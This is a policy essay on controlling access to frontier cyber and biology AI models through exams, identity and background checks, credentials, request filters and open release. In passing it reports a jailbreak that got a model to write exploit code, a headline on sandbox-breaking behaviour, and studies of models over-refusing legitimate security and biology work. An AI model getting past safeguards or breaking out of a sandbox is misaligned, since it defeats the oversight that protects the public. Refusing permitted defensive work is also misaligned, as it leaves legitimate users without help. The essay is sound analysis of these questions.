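Testing candidates at exam centres doesn't rule out cheating. In *From metal detectors to eyeglass checks, US exams confront AI cheating*, Han (2026) describes American centres that scan candidates with metal detectors, inspect their glasses and repeat the search after every break. Few cases of cheating with smart glasses on major American exams have become public, and Han notes that this could reflect good security or poor detection.

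AI help is a particular problem for hacking exams, because models that can take over AISI's defended test network could presumably handle an exam's six laboratory machines. OffSec bans chatbots from almost all its exams because it considers them equivalent to help from another person. But it doesn't make candidates switch off features such as the AI summaries in Google's search results, so the boundary between permitted and banned AI help is already unclear. CREST's offline exam measures unaided skill more reliably.

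It is odd, though, to demand unaided skill from people applying to use an AI model. OffSec's AI policy allows chatbots in only one exam, the OSEE, its expert exam in writing exploits. An access exam should also allow AI, and should supply the model itself. It would then test whether candidates can direct and check the model's work, and supervisors would only need to stop candidates from using a second AI to make those judgements for them.

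### Safety training in laboratories

Biologists have long had to learn safe handling. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must train staff in biosafety, security and incident response, repeat the training every year, and record how they checked that each person understood it. The Justice Department also assesses each individual. Regulators therefore treat training as protection against mistakes and use a separate check to identify dangerous people.

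Training doesn't reliably prevent mistakes either. In 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, sent other laboratories anthrax samples that it had not properly killed, potentially exposing dozens of staff. The people who prepared the samples were specialists in handling dangerous bacteria. The agency's own investigation mainly blamed the lack of an approved written plan for the experiment. This suggests that the company should ask for a plan for each risky project as well as a certificate, because a virologist who has passed a safety test may later propose a quite different project.

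### Matching capabilities to defenders

*Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 proposal for giving defenders a lead over attackers, makes competence one half of its method for choosing users. It first grades the model on a scale from no hacking skill to that of a well-resourced state, using the model's best score in any area. The grade helps the developer decide whether to promote access, manage it or deny it by default. Promoting access can go as far as releasing the model openly. The developer denies access by default to capabilities such as a tool that gives a small criminal group the powers of a state, but still admits a handful of defenders.

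The other half of the method grades defenders on "criticality", which is how much depends on them, and "maturity", which combines the security of their own systems with their ability to use AI tools. Three kinds of defender get priority. The last column of the table is a judgement about how each would do in a competence test.

| Defender | Criticality | Maturity | Examples | Likely test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
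| Keystone defenders | High | High | Apple, Microsoft, large cloud and security companies | Pass easily |
| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Many energy, water and transport operators | Often fail |
| Lower-criticality force multipliers | Low | High | Independent researchers, bug bounty hunters, universities | Pass |

Keystone defenders hardly need an exam, since an institutional route already suits them. A test makes most sense for force multipliers. There may be tens of thousands of skilled ones, many have no organisation behind them, and a company can't get to know them all. Even so, *Asymmetry by Design* predicts that they would be among the first to lose access if a model's capabilities or the risk of misuse rose sharply, because they are so numerous and hard to oversee.

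### Those who need access most may be unable to pass

Critical organizations with little security expertise are the hardest problem for the case for testing competence. A rural hospital or a small water utility may have one general IT worker and no one who could pass the OSCP. A strict competence test would exclude it because it lacks security expertise, which is also why it needs help.

*Asymmetry by Design* strongly recommends giving advanced access only to defenders who meet a baseline for security, compliance and the capacity to adopt the tools. It also puts low-maturity critical actors near the front of the queue, though some of these organisations lack that capacity. One suggested requirement is a record of resolving security incidents, which a utility that has never detected an intrusion can't supply.

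Waiving the test would be risky because mistakes can cause damage. Many power and water companies run control equipment that is decades old, and a careless scan can crash it. An AI agent looking for flaws could take a pump offline and cause the sort of outage it was meant to prevent.

The usual reply is to let a competent firm use the model on the hospital's behalf, through the kinds of managed service and restricted product that Anthropic already allows. The test then applies to the firm, and one qualified team can protect hundreds of customers. Anthropic also requires a managed service's staff to review the work before the customer receives it, and a named officer of the firm to sign off on the application.

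An example with invented numbers shows why this is often better than lowering the pass mark. Suppose full use of the model would prevent $400,000 a year of expected damage to a hospital. The hospital's own untrained staff would prevent half of that but have a 5% chance of causing a $3 million outage, for an expected net benefit of $50,000. A service that prevents 80% of the damage, has a 0.5% chance of causing the same outage and charges $60,000 would bring an expected net benefit of $245,000. If the hospital can't afford the service, it gets nothing, which is worse than letting its untrained staff try. A public subsidy for the service would be worthwhile in that case.

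*Asymmetry by Design* gives the same warning about cost for its most restrictive scheme, in which the model's owner would attack organisations' systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The price could shut out the organisations that most need the service. The owner would also need access to sensitive systems. A list of flaws is little use to a hospital with nobody to repair them, so a good contract would include repairs.

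The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because the neediest organisations often don't need the most dangerous capabilities. *Asymmetry by Design* reviews five attacks or campaigns against critical infrastructure and finds that bad configuration was wholly or mostly to blame in each. In 2021, attackers got into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, through a remote login that required only a password. A model could detect that weakness without being able to write exploits. However, these cases predate models that find new software flaws cheaply, so such flaws may matter more in future attacks.

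### An exam worth using

A defensible exam would take place at a test centre, with the model supplied and no other devices allowed. The candidate would receive a simulated network and a client's written authorisation to test part of it. The model would report 20 suspected flaws, perhaps eight of them real, and the candidate would have to sort them and propose repairs. At some point the model would suggest a promising step into a system that the authorisation doesn't cover, and the candidate should stop it. A final task would involve a flaw in another company's software, and the examiner would assess whom the candidate tells and when.

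CREST already requires candidates to pass both parts of its exam. An access exam could likewise require separate passes in skill and careful handling, so that skill doesn't make up for carelessness, and automatically fail anyone who attacks a system without authorisation. A short section on the rules could be open-book. The fee should be closer to the $100 for the SEC's proposed exam than to OffSec's $1,699, and a pass should expire after a year or when a much stronger model arrives. A biology version would need different tasks, and examiners would have to avoid teaching candidates anything dangerous.

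To find out whether the exam works, a company could deliberately recreate the accident that made the adviser study possible. It could randomly give half the candidates a version with much more on safe handling, then compare how often admitted candidates from each group attack systems outside the authorised scope or publish flaws too early, and what share of their reports maintainers accept. It should also let some people who fail use the model under close supervision. If they do as well as those who passed, the exam is excluding people unnecessarily.

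Suppose 2% of users make a serious handling mistake each year, and the better version halves that. By a standard calculation, each group would need about 2,300 people to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the better version cuts mistakes by only a quarter, as in the adviser study, each group would need about 10,800. Deliberate misuse is too rare to study this way. If 1 user in 5,000 were malicious and an exam halved that, the company would need about 235,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

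## The case for checking identity, background and purpose

Almost everyone can prove who they are, including a self-employed tester who belongs to no institution and a malware analyst whose employer forbids publication. Supporters of identity and vetting criteria would therefore let anyone apply, and would judge each applicant on their identity, background and intended use of the model.

### Why a name matters after admission

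Once a company has checked a user's passport, it can connect everything the user does to one person, keep that person out after it closes the account, and give the police a name. But the company learns very little from the passport about whether the user will misuse the model.

Identity checks can make it harder for misusers who have been caught to return. The earlier example, in which monitoring stops 80% of misusers, assumed that they don't come back, but an anonymous misuser can open another account with a new email address. If monitoring has an 80% chance of catching each attempt, someone who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once. Suppose identity checks limit the same person to three attempts, one under their own name and two under stolen ones. Their chance of getting through falls to 49%, or to 20% if they can't get a stolen identity and are left with only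 one attempt. These numbers are invented, and the benefit depends on how easily criminals can borrow or buy someone else's identity.

A verified identity also makes a record of careful use more convincing, because the company knows that the same person built it.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) made this case a week after Anthropic announced its hand-picked Glasswing partners. OpenAI wanted to base access on objective criteria, such as strong know-your-customer (KYC) and identity checks, and planned to automate them over time. It didn't think it was practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

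### Identity, background and purpose are separate questions

Suppose a freelance tester wants to use a model to attack a hospital's booking system. A passport and a live photo would show who the tester is. A search of court records would turn up any conviction for fraud or hacking. A signed contract, confirmed by a phone call to the hospital, would show that it had agreed to the test.

A tester could pass any one of these checks and fail the others. Many criminals have genuine passports, and a first-time offender has a clean record. An honest tester may have a contract that covers the booking system but not the patient database. Companies tend to call all these checks "verification", so a company that says it verifies its users may investigate their backgrounds or do little more than scan their driving licences.

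The answers also go out of date at different speeds. A passport may be valid for ten years, but a testing contract may last two weeks, so a company that reviews purpose only at admission soon no longer knows what the user is working on.

### What AI companies can take from banks

Banks' KYC checks have three stages. In the first, customer identification, an American bank collects a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verifies who they are. If the customer is a company, the bank must normally also identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it, which makes it harder for a criminal to hide behind a shell company.

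The bank then carries out customer due diligence, which means learning what the account is for, working out what activity to expect, and watching for anything that doesn't fit. It reserves enhanced due diligence for riskier customers, such as foreign officials who might be hiding bribes. The table gives an invented example of each stage.

| Stage | At a bank | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Verifies the identity of a café's owner | Verifies a tester's passport, or a testing firm and its owners |
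| Customer due diligence | Expects $30,000 a month in card payments and investigates when $400,000 arrives from abroad | Expects tests of online shops and investigates when the account starts probing a power company |
| Enhanced due diligence | Asks a foreign official to document the source of their wealth | Asks for the power company's written permission, calls the power company, and limits access to the systems it named |

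Due diligence carries over well from banking to AI, because an AI company can compare a user's later activity with the purpose they declared. *Know Your Scientist* relies on the same comparison in biology. An AI company also has more information than a bank, which sees amounts and account numbers but not the conversations behind a payment.

However, a security researcher is much less predictable than a café. The researcher may switch from web browsers to hospital pumps within a week because a client called, and trying odd things is part of the job. A system that flags every departure from the declared purpose would raise a lot of false alarms. One fix is to let users update their purpose in a minute or two, and to investigate only if they fail to do so or if the new purpose is much riskier.

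### OpenAI's programme, from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI has built the largest test of identity-based access so far. It launched the programme, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), as a pilot on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's filters were interfering with honest security work. Individuals could reduce this interference by verifying their identity, and research teams that needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation.

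In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refuses fewer security requests, for vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

OpenAI reorganised Daybreak into two tiers on 10 August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work, including writing exploits.

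OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the outer filters but leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so passing its checks barely helps a user with this kind of work. The test is a poor measure of Blue's value to malware analysts, who rarely need to bypass a login.

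OpenAI has since released stronger models, and Blue unlocks less on them. The table follows the current rules on OpenAI's help page.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
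| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

The August announcement offered both tiers to individuals, but Red is now open only to organisations, with a few exceptions. An individual who passes every check therefore gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who has passed none. OpenAI says it is working on relaxing Astra's refusals for Blue users. It argued for identity checks over hand-picking, but for now it relies on institutions for its most capable models, as Anthropic does. This reliance is reasonable if one person could do much more harm by misusing these models, but it suggests that OpenAI doesn't think an identity check is enough by itself.

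### What OpenAI asks of applicants

Before starting the identity check, individuals must be at least 18, live in a region where Daybreak is available, and pay for an eligible ChatGPT plan. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces ordinary logins with stronger ones, and register a physical security key, a small device that proves its owner is present. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide specifies a certified key whose secret code can't be copied to another device. The identity check also has to establish age, so it presumably uses a government document such as a passport.

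Like Anthropic's login rules, the key mainly protects against theft, but it also makes an account harder to sell because the buyer needs the key too. Users who turn off the security settings can lose their approval, and must then verify their identity again and reapply.

Organisations have a separate process, in which one of their administrators must apply. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security expertise and planned work. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures won't prevent all misuse. After approval, an administrator must turn on Daybreak for particular users or projects. An organisation using GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also send its requests from approved internet addresses.

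Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes an exception for approved partners, which can build the models into security products and managed services.

When deciding whether to grant access, OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Considering that last factor makes sense under the admission rule because it concerns benefit. But it requires the kind of judgement about who deserves access that OpenAI said in April it wanted to avoid. A well-known researcher will find it much easier to satisfy than a beginner, even if both have proved their identity.

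Automated identity checks can also fail for many people at once. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected, and invited those users to reapply.

### NTI's framework for biological tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which NTI published in January, is the most detailed proposal in biology for matching checks to risk. It covers specialised tools trained on biological data, not general chatbots. The checks depend on how dangerous the tool is and on whether users download it or only send requests to the developer's servers.

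| Risk level | Example | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of many proteins or genomes, not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
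| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments confirming its predictions | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access |

To set a level, developers first consider how someone could misuse the tool, for example to make a toxin more harmful or help a pathogen evade detection. A tool may belong at a higher level if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike any on record, or works across many organisms.

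The checks become stricter in three steps. To confirm that someone is identifiable and legitimate, the developer checks an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. If users must have a reason for access, the developer also makes a video call or inspects government ID, and looks for signs that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. If a training course on preventing misuse exists, the developer checks that the user has completed it. If access requires a specific project, the developer examines grant documents or contacts someone else at the institution who knows about the work.

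Despite its name, the "reason for access" step mostly examines who the applicant is. A virologist who has a passport and has published ten papers could pass it without describing any experiment. People who use even the riskiest tools on the developer's servers therefore never have to show a specific project. Carter and Butchello instead rely on oversight, such as watching for unusual numbers of requests and flagging designs related to dangerous pathogens, but they describe these monitoring methods as underdeveloped. The scientists in the five worrying cases that Gounder discusses would probably have passed an identity check.

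The authors offer these checks as guidance and expect developers to adapt them. Many of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria, because the usual evidence of legitimacy favours rich, established institutions.

### How DNA synthesis firms check customers

Carter and Butchello based their checks partly on those of companies that make DNA to order. When a customer orders a harmless sequence, good practice is to check that they belong to an institution. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the company asks about the customer's identity, scientific background and project. It often also asks for documents showing that the institution is legitimate and for a biosafety officer's signed approval, which is more than Carter and Butchello ask for at their highest risk level. They ask for less because an AI tool produces only information, while a DNA company ships physical material.

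DNA companies can match their questions to what the customer orders. A researcher could buy harmless genes for five years and have to explain a project only when ordering something dangerous. An AI company could likewise ask for a project description only when a user first raises a sensitive topic. This would be harder than with DNA, because a user may approach the topic gradually or split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts.

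### Life-science access programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their most capable biology tools, and both put more weight on purpose than they do in cybersecurity. OpenAI launched GPT‑Rosalind, a specialised life sciences model, in April for approved American companies and other organisations (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

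OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that goes further in selecting users by purpose. OpenAI pays for GPT-Rosalind access for developers building defences against biological threats, such as early-warning systems and epidemic models. Universities, non-profits and companies with a public mission can apply from any country. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds software that screens DNA orders. OpenAI also extended access to selected US government and allied partners, and to CEPI, a coalition that speeds up vaccine development.

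Choosing people who do defensive work raises the expected benefit of giving them access, but it does less to reduce the chance of misuse, and even honest defensive work can produce dangerous results. Carter and Butchello describe a Microsoft-led study of whether AI tools could disguise dangerous DNA sequences so that DNA companies' screening would miss them. The team wanted to find weaknesses so that companies could fix them, but it restricted access to some of its own tools and data after deciding that they could help someone get past screening.

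Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 answers ordinary users' questions about elementary biology and medicine, but Anthropic redirects their research and development queries to its less capable Opus models. Approved life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 for that work. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only some US organisations had access to it, and the company was working with the government to admit more, including partners abroad.

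SecureBio's BioTIER test set helps show where these checks are worthwhile by sorting topics into open, verified-only and off-limits groups. Checking a user's identity matters only for the verified-only group. A student asking how vaccines work shouldn't have to prove who they are, and off-limits topics are so dangerous that even a small chance of admitting the wrong person is too high. Companies that move open topics into the verified-only group, perhaps because verification feels safer than open access, impose unnecessary checks on users.

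### How the US government vets people who handle dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program is the best working example of vetting, because it checks everyone who will have access to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Congress created the current checks in 2001 and 2002, after someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians. A laboratory worker submits a form and fingerprints to the FBI, which searches criminal, immigration and national security records. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture then decides whether to grant access, for up to three years at a time.

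The law disqualifies anyone with a conviction or pending indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. It also disqualifies fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and people whom a court has found mentally incompetent or committed to a mental institution. Citizens of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, can't have access unless they are permanent residents. Officials can also refuse people whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or who work as agents of a foreign power.

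Most of these rules are easier to apply than judgments of character made in an interview, but several are poor indicators of intent. An Iranian doctoral student on a visa may be no more dangerous than an American one, and a ten-year-old conviction for tax fraud is weak evidence of whether someone would release a virus.

A search of records also misses people who have never been in trouble. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters that killed five people, though he died before any trial. He had worked at the laboratory for years without a criminal record, so a records search would probably have cleared him. A supervisor may notice that a colleague has become erratic long before the behaviour leads to a court record. Rules adopted in 2012 also require laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to assess whether staff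 are suitable before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards.

An AI company can't copy this system by itself, because it has no right to search the FBI's intelligence records. It could ask the government to do the search for a small top tier. It would be much harder to extend the search to the hundreds of thousands of defenders who Anthropic thinks will eventually need access. The search would also work badly for foreign applicants, because the FBI may have no information about a researcher in Brazil and would have to rely on the Brazilian police.

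### What the checks cost in privacy

Monitoring makes a verified identity useful, but it also means the company keeps records of sensitive work under the user's real name. A tester's conversations may describe exactly how to break into the systems of a client that hasn't fixed the flaw yet. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no record of a customer's requests, for its more permissive models. Daybreak approval doesn't include that arrangement.

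Anthropic is trying a compromise for enterprise customers of Fable 5.1. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. This should work well when an honest bank has one malicious employee, but it would work badly if the whole company were malicious, because the people reviewing the alarms would be the ones who caused them. A freelancer has no separate staff to review the alarms.

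Companies also have to protect the identity documents they collect. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a contractor. A similar leak from an access programme would be worse, because it would give criminals and foreign spies a list of people who can use restricted hacking models.

Some people will avoid legitimate research if they know a company is recording it. Someone investigating government spyware may not want their name in a database that the government could demand, and a virologist may avoid asking how a pathogen evades immunity in case the question looks suspicious later. The size of this effect is very uncertain, because a company can't count the questions people decided not to ask.

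### Credentials that reveal less

A portable credential could reduce the number of companies that hold identity documents. A university, professional body or government agency would check a researcher once and issue a digitally signed statement, such as "this person is a qualified microbiologist and passed a background check in 2026". The researcher would keep the statement on a phone and present it to any AI company. If 100,000 people each applied to ten companies that collected documents themselves, those companies would hold a million copies. With portable credentials, only the issuers would need to see the documents.

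Cryptography can also hide the researcher's name. The phone can prove that a trusted issuer signed the statement without showing the rest of it, much as someone can prove they are over 18 without revealing their birthday. EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets with this kind of selective disclosure by the end of 2026.

Complete anonymity would lose most of the benefit of identity checks, because the company couldn't keep out someone who had misused its model or help the police find them. A better design would give each researcher a different permanent pseudonym at each company. The company could ban the pseudonym, and the credential's issuer could reveal the name behind it under a court order. Companies couldn't easily combine their records on one person, which protects privacy but makes it harder to notice someone who spreads a dangerous project across several models.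 The issuer could address this by revoking the credential everywhere after a confirmed case of misuse.

Pseudonyms would do little to protect researchers who fear the government, since its courts can unmask them. They also don't hide the conversations, which may identify a researcher in a small field.

A credential can carry proof of identity and the result of a background check from one company to another, because neither changes much from month to month. A researcher's purpose changes with every project, so each company would still have to ask about it regularly.

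## The case for controlling requests instead of choosing people

Vouching, exams and passport checks all sort people, and each turns away some who would have done good with access. Critics of sorting offer two alternatives. Universal filtering would give everyone the same model and block harmful requests, whoever sends them. Wide release would give powerful capabilities to as many people as possible. Its supporters argue that concentrated access is dangerous and that defenders outnumber attackers. The two plans conflict because a company can enforce a filter only while it keeps the model on its own servers, and many supporters of wide release want people to have the model files.

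### One filter for everyone

Universal filtering avoids most of the problems with checking people. The company holds no passport scans that could leak, and a freelance tester gets the same answers as a bank. An approved user who turns malicious or a thief with a stolen account would also get the same refusals as everybody else.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content instead of the user's stated intentions. The criteria are how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack is, how complex the task is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. A filter built this way would block a request for software that encrypts a company's files and deletes the backups, because defenders have little use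 for it. It should allow a question about how a known piece of malware survives a restart, which defenders often need to know.

The hard cases are requests that both attackers and defenders need to make. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's hacking filters sorts requests into four groups. Anthropic blocks prohibited uses such as ransomware, aims to allow benign ones such as installing patches, and allows many low-risk dual-use requests. The fourth group, high-risk dual use, includes writing exploits and breaking into systems. Penetration testers do this every day, and Anthropic says their work differs from an attack only in who is doing it and with what authorisation.

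The request itself doesn't show whether the sender is a lawful tester or an attacker. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for an exploit, and 990 of them are lawful testers. A filter that judges only the text must either block them all or answer them all. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the harmful requests are identical to the lawful ones. A longer conversation offers more clues, but an attacker can fake them.

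Users can say that they have permission, but this may make a model more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation, against 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded those prompts to remove the mention, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

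Campbell and colleagues see this as a failure to take authorisation into account. It is annoying for the students, but if a model relaxed its restrictions whenever someone claimed to be authorised, attackers could make the same claim, so authorisation can only help a filter if somebody has verified it.

### What filters block and what they miss

Published error rates vary greatly, partly because they measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an improved version of Anthropic's filters would have refused only 0.05% of live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. But most people never ask about anything hazardous. If virologists sent 1 in every 1,000 requests and the filter blocked half of theirs and no others, it would still refuse only 0.05% of all requests. The 12.2% figure is more useful to a specialist because it covers only legitimate security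 work. The refusal rate also varied widely by task: the models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and none about analysing logs.

Those models are old, and Anthropic now puts much of the work they refused, such as taking malware apart to study it, in its benign group. But its filters for Fable 5 were stricter than any before. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests affected by the safeguards, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

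Anthropic has since removed many of these errors. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was a delay of weeks or months. In August, Anthropic removed most of those blocks by rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, without checking anyone's identity. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before.

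Misses are harder to count, because a successful attacker doesn't report them. Filters do very well against people who simply ask. In the comparison of Anthropic's access tiers, the ordinary safeguards stopped every task. The danger comes from jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get past the safeguards. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. It had found none for Fable 5 by the end of June, but it thinks it is probably impossible to make a model completely immune to jailbreaks.

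Anthropic's response to a jailbreak that June reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops this technique over 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic already knew about this technique, so the 99% figure is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop a new one.

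### Anthropic's pause

According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic judged in November 2026 that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers.

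The pause on general release lasts until the filters improve. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model.

The pause is fairly strong evidence against relying on filters alone, because Anthropic loses sales by admitting the problem. But the company also benefits from a reputation for caution, and its announcement gave no error rates. The pause is consistent with what Anthropic said about Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, because a filter that misses 1 harmful request in 10,000 may be good enough for one model and far too weak for another that can do a hundred times as much damage.

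If a company relies on filtering every user's requests and the filter isn't good enough, it must withhold the model from everyone or accept the risk. With eligibility criteria, it could also release the model to only a few people.

### The argument for wide release

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) made an early case for wide release. Howard, who writes for the AI education group fast.ai, was opposing proposals to license AI developers, but his argument also applies to access tiers. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used for blackmail, so the only way to prevent misuse is to limit the public to a narrow, controlled service. People with the full model, including company staff and anyone who steals a copy, would then have a huge advantage over everyone else, and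 that advantage would grow as AI improves.

Howard would trust society with the full models instead. Most people would use them "to create, and to protect", and experts everywhere could look for threats and counter them. The law would punish harmful uses, and governments would secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for making society more resilient to misuse instead of trying to stop capabilities from spreading, and for putting most defences outside the model. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for a scam, which is also an argument against universal filtering.

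The critics of 2026 mostly ask for less than Howard did. The Stimson Center warns about gated releases consolidating power. Campbell and colleagues want filters that recognise legitimate work, but they also support Howard's case by arguing that refusals burden defenders, who work within their employers' rules, while attackers can switch to tools that never refuse.

One attacker can hit a thousand hospitals, so having more defenders than attackers isn't enough to make wide release safe. The argument that defenders outnumber attackers is strongest in software, where one person's repair can protect millions of users. It is much weaker in biology, because nobody can send everyone an update that makes them immune to a new virus. Under the earlier admission rule, admitting everyone made sense only when misuse could do fairly limited harm, so wide release is right for many capabilities but not for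 the most destructive ones.

Howard also thought that society had time to work this out, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That is much harder to believe now that models can take over defended networks by themselves. The worry about power has held up better, because it applies even if restrictions prevent all misuse.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

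Another argument for wide release is that everyone will soon have these capabilities anyway. On 24 April 2026, 17 days after Anthropic announced it would restrict Mythos Preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro under a licence that lets anyone download, change and use it. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026) argues that restricting Mythos gains time if it is ten times better than V4-Pro at finding flaws, and is mostly symbolic if it is only 1.5 times better.

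Nobody had published that comparison when the article appeared in May. The article instead cites a chatbot leaderboard from March, where Anthropic's best model scored 1503 and DeepSeek's scored 1424. This gap means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. But the scores predate V4-Pro, exclude the unreleased Mythos, and measure people's preferences, which have little to do with hacking ability.

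The size of the gap also depends on the task. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the more basic kinds in open-source programs, compared with 150 to 175 for the company's earlier models. On a test of exploiting the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Opus 4.6 almost never did. A free model could match Mythos at finding flaws well before it matched Mythos at turning them into attacks.

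There is some evidence that this is happening. When Anthropic checked the flaws in Amazon's report, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, could find them and write the same exploit demonstration, as could several of Anthropic's and OpenAI's weaker models. Anthropic had a reason to play down the report, and it stresses that none of this was Mythos-level work. Still, these results mean that blocking those requests kept very little from attackers.

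The table applies AISI's 2025 estimate of a 6 to 10 month lag in hacking to two results from AISI's test networks. AISI has since found a shorter lag, so the dates in the table may be too late.

| Result by a restricted or guarded model | AISI's report | Free equivalent after 6 months | Free equivalent after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview completes a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts | April 2026 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
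| GPT-6.2 Astra takes over a hardened network in 12 of 12 | December 2026 | June 2027 | October 2027 |

Based on these figures, a free model as good as Mythos Preview may already exist or be weeks away, while one as good as Astra is probably at least several months away. This is a projection, not a test result, and free models may take longer to catch up on long attacks than on short tasks. Still, the projection is close to the timing Anthropic predicted in June.

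In biology, the answer depends on the type of model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a detailed assessment of 57 leading specialised tools, such as those that design proteins. Of the tools that the assessors classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so for these there is no gap. Leaving dangerous data out of training doesn't reliably help either. The developers of Evo 2, a downloadable model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, but other researchers trained it further on 110 such viruses and gave it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

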